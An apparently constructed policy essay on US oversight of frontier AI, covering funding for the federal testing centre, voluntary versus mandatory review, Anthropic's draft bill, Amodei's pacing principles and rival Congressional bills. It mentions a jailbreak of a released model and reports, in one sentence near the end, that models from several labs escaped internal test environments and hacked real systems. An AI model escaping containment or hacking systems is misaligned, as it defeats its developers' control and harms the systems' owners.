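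The White House is also an unstable place to put a technical body. Susie Wiles, the former chief of staff, had coordinated AI policy for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* described the gap that staff upheavals left. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). If the centre's influence rests on personal ties to a few officials, it has to rebuild that influence whenever they leave.

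### Who else could pay for the work, or do it?

Several proposals in Congress would give the centre more money. H.R. 9363, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. A separate draft bill he led with Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

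The administration could act sooner by moving money within NIST. According to IFP, about 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories. Other agencies could also buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff, but IFP considered this too piecemeal to support even the limited version.

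IFP also supports a foundation through which companies and charities could fund fellowships and partnerships at NIST. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may sincerely want a competent reviewer, but it should not pay the reviewer's staff. IFP would keep the core work publicly funded, and that would have to remain true when the centre reviewed a donor's model.

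Outside testers could do some of the work. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for income. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra check takes time, which matters when the whole window is 30 days. The centres also depend on the Pentagon, which is fighting Anthropic in court, so Anthropic might not regard them as neutral.

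Private evaluators such as METR have skills that the government struggles to hire, and CAISI's remit lets it make agreements with them. Their weakness is that developers usually invite them and decide what they see. The government could avoid this by choosing and paying the evaluators and setting the terms of access itself. IFP's 10% share for contracts would give a centre with a $10 million budget about $850,000 a year for this, less than the annual cost of three employees. A centre with $84 million would have about $7 million, enough to hire private teams for busy periods while its own staff handled classified tests and emergencies.

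## Should review stay voluntary or be set in law?

Under voluntary review, even a well-funded reviewing body could not compel a developer to show it a model or act on its findings. Congress could give it that power by law, but had not done so by 2 December 2026, when VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Eleven weeks earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for oversight and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Unusually, several of the companies that a law would bind are asking for one, while people close to the president are resisting.

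### The case for keeping review voluntary

Ball and Frazier made the fullest case for voluntary review in May, arguing that fear of bad publicity would lead companies to accept "a specific, time-bound testing window" without a statute. They imagined a company releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections and then being blamed for a disputed result. Officials can also change voluntary tests as soon as models change.

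But Ball and Frazier assumed that the tests would be "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations". A month later, President Trump's order made the benchmark classified, and officials have since withheld the framework too. A company has less to fear from a headline about skipping a test if nobody outside knows which models officials asked to see. (Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor notes in Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.)

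David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, is more worried about who would benefit from a law. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would get rules they can afford to follow and start-ups can't. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a company with $20 million would spend half.

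The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's earlier proposals also had size thresholds. Such limits would exempt most start-ups, but VandeHei and Allen noted that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A law that exempts small developers to avoid capture may therefore miss some models that nobody can withdraw once users have downloaded them.

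Sacks also thinks the law already restrains developers. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that in September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability. A company that knows it will pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to hold back a dangerous model without being told to.

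Amodei agrees that liability should stay but wants regulation "in addition to" it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). His argument is stronger where the harm could be very large. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. There will soon be some evidence from Europe, since from 9 December the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

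The strongest objection to voluntary review is that the companies that most need it can opt out. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Five companies have announced testing agreements with CAISSI. Amazon is not one of them, although its open-weight model, Ergo, was about level with Fable 5 in Raschka's comparison of general ability. Defenders of the voluntary scheme can reply that the five include the makers of the strongest American models, and that a US law could not easily reach Moonshot or DeepSeek either.

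### The case for a power to block

On 10 June, two days before officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse unsafe releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. His refusal on 12 June did not necessarily contradict the essay, because he had proposed a legal power tied to tests, and officials instead made a series of phone calls about a jailbreak he considered minor.

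His second attempt came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
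- A company would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would pace the frontier, for instance by blocking models that reach a set level of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposal that would let officials stop a release, a training run or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". Officials would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Amodei suggested that CAISSI could decide when a pause is warranted, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

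A statute could require officials to state in writing what is wrong with a model, give the company a fixed number of days to answer, say what repair would end the restriction, and name a court or panel to hear an appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections when it received the export-control letter in June. The EU's AI Act already provides for several of them.

A procedure does not make the underlying judgement easier, though. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because people know so little about how to measure these risks. He still supports giving the government this power, despite seeing "many huge problems" with it, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their profits against public safety.

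People who distrust the government can cite a federal judge's finding this year that the Pentagon unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A law that lets officials stop any frontier model would give a vindictive official much more power than a supply chain label does. Supporters of such a law reply that export controls already give officials this kind of power, with almost no procedure. That reply holds only if the new law also stops officials from using export controls this way. If Congress created a careful blocking process but left the Commerce Department free to send another letter like the one in June, officials in a hurry would probably send a letter instead of using the new process.

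### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

Anthropic had already shown Congress a much narrower draft bill. Politico obtained the confidential draft and published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

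Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company and its models periodically. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To block the model, the government would then have to show a court that the risk was real.

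Anthropic's draft bill made safety advocates furious, or "viscerally angry" in one phrase reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was far weaker than the main rival bill and would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model.

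The word "imminent" in the draft is probably a bigger obstacle than having to go to court. Judges can issue emergency orders within a day or two, and they are a useful check on officials. But someone who used a model to plan a biological weapon might need months to build it, so on the day of release the risk could be grave without being imminent. If officials waited until an attack was close before acting on an open-weight model, thousands of people would already have copies. The draft would almost certainly not have let officials block Fable 5 on the evidence of Amazon's jailbreak, which had exposed known or planted flaws, and Anthropic would call that limit a strength.

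Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Anthropic's ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would settle for. This is a fair point about negotiation, because lawmakers rarely end up stricter than the industry's opening offer.

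Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded lab, as being on the defensive. The company said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrode some state laws. In his November essay, Amodei went further, arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. His "unacceptable risk" test would also let officials act much earlier than the draft's "imminent" test. No public text yet shows whether Anthropic will ask Congress for the stronger version.

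### What is before Congress

The rival bill comes from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In June they published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, and by October Hashim was comparing Anthropic's text with their FRONTIER Act.

The June draft would cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Your AI Reference (2026). They would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a year-long violation. That is 73% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.7% for one with $50 billion, so the fines would deter the smaller company far more. Quartz reported that Anthropic's June proposals tie penalties to worldwide revenue, which avoids this disparity.

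In exchange, the draft would override many state AI laws for three years. A safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, the LawAI researcher who had doubted the legality of the June order, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress cut back the override.

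Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). Anthropic says it wants regulation, but evidently it could still delay the bill by objecting to the details.

None of these proposals had become law by early December, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will control the next House. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he was open to a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Such a committee could demand the secret review framework even if Congress passed no legislation.

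Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the possibility of a veto as pressure towards a light-touch law. If he is right about the president, disclosure duties are much more likely to become law over the next two years than a power to block releases.

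### Disclosure, self-regulation and private evaluators

California already has a disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Companies can choose how to manage severe risks, but they must disclose their methods and the evidence behind them, and report serious incidents. State bodies can then check the claims, but companies don't need state approval to release a model. Ziosi describes the approach as a response to a dilemma, in which a law written too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed. Disclosure produces some of that evidence. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

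The weakness of transparency rules is that a company can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Amodei, whose company first supported such rules, now wants "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Ziosi expects California to need better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Still, disclosure would have helped in June, when customers, rival companies and Congress were arguing about a jailbreak that almost none of them had seen described.

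OpenAI proposed a plan that goes further than disclosure. Federal evaluation would be compulsory and have a deadline, but officials could not stop a release. The plan would guarantee that officials see the model, and it would give them little power to abuse. If the model did badly, however, they could still only ask the company to withdraw it, though they would have test results to point to. The main criticism in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines the plan, is that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the scheme would need.

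| Proposal or law | What a developer must do | What officials can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Disclose its safety methods, report serious incidents | Check the company's claims |
| OpenAI's plan (June) | Undergo federal evaluation | Ask for changes |
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Publish a framework, undergo audits twice a year | Seek fines for violations |
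| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Undergo periodic private evaluation | Block it after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei's principles (November) | Assess risks, undergo testing, admit embedded evaluators | Block its release, training or internal use after a set process |

The White House may prefer an industry body. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, may permit developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have such a body, which writes rules and can fine or expel members under a federal regulator's supervision. An AI equivalent would let people who understand the technology write the standards and revise them quickly.

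Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. Sacks's complaint about capture applies at least as strongly to self-regulation, because the largest developers would write the rules themselves. He has already accused them of wanting relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". A federal supervisor with power to reject an industry body's rules would reduce both dangers, but it would need a statute and expert staff, which self-regulation is supposed to make unnecessary.

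Nearly every plan includes private evaluators, and how far anyone can trust them depends on how they are approved, chosen and paid. Amodei's principles would have the government license them, whereas the October draft only required them to register. An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no payment depends on a result, because the developer can hire someone else next time. Anthropic already has staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company, and Sacks has questioned METR's independence.

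The Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research centres as assessors, and they would not have this problem. The proposal follows FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check cloud services before a federal agency decides whether to authorise them. The plan could go ahead without Congress, but a developer could still decline to take part.

### Where the sides part

Most of these people would accept good tests and competent testers. They disagree about how often things go wrong with and without a blocking power, and how much each mistake costs. In a given year, a blocking law does better than a voluntary scheme if

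d × H > w × C + D

where d is the number of dangerous releases that the law would stop and the voluntary scheme would miss, H is the harm from each, w is the number of releases that officials block without good reason, C is the cost of each wrongful block, and D is the cost of delay to everyone else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that blocking a dangerous release prevents $5 billion in harm, each wrongly blocked release costs $200 million, and the law's other costs are $1 billion a year. If there is one dangerous release a year, the law is worth having as long as officials wrongly block fewer than 20 others a year. If there is only one every ten years, the law's average benefit falls to $0.5 billion a year. That is less than its other costs, so the law does more harm than good even if officials never wrongly block a release.

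#### How often would a dangerous model get through?

Nobody has reported a developer releasing a model over the objections of its government testers, but the reviews are secret, so this is weak support for keeping review voluntary. Each year, CAISI could publish how many covered models it never got to test and how many were released with a serious problem it had found still unfixed, without naming any company. If both totals stayed near zero for a year or two, Amodei's case for mandatory review would be much weaker. If they were high, Ball and Frazier's argument that reputation is enough would be hard to defend.

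Review that happens only before release would miss some dangers, whether it is voluntary or required by law. Johnson reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments over the summer, in some cases hacking real systems. Amodei's principles cover training and internal use partly for this reason. Incident reports under SB 53 should show how common such escapes are. If escapes turn out to be the main source of harm, the argument over releases will matter less than it now seems to.

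#### How often would officials misuse the power?

Sacks's allies cite the retaliation ruling and the unexplained letter of 12 June as evidence of what officials do with discretion, while supporters of a statute cite them as evidence of what officials do when no procedure binds them. The EU's law is the nearest test of a statute. If the European Commission orders a withdrawal, gives reasons and wins on appeal, American sceptics will have less to fear from a similar law. If it uses the threat of withdrawal to extract unrelated concessions, supporters should want a narrower power, perhaps closer to the court hearing in Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department could provide some evidence now by publishing what it knew about Fable 5 when it acted.

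#### Does delay help foreign rivals?

Parekh reported that Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A 30-day review equals between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead, but a developer can keep training its next model during the review, so a late release mostly costs it sales.

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He estimated that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months. These estimates are uncertain and come from one group's model, but they imply that Amodei's waiting period would reduce the United States' lead far more than a power to block releases would.

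The two men draw different lessons from this. Amodei rejects a general pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wants tighter export controls to protect the American lead. Lifland thinks making these systems safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so he wants a pause in AI research and an agreement with China. If China accepted verifiable limits, the fear of losing the race would be a weaker reason to keep review voluntary. If Chinese labs instead closed the gap while American releases waited months for approval, even supporters of a power to block releases would have to consider shorter review deadlines.
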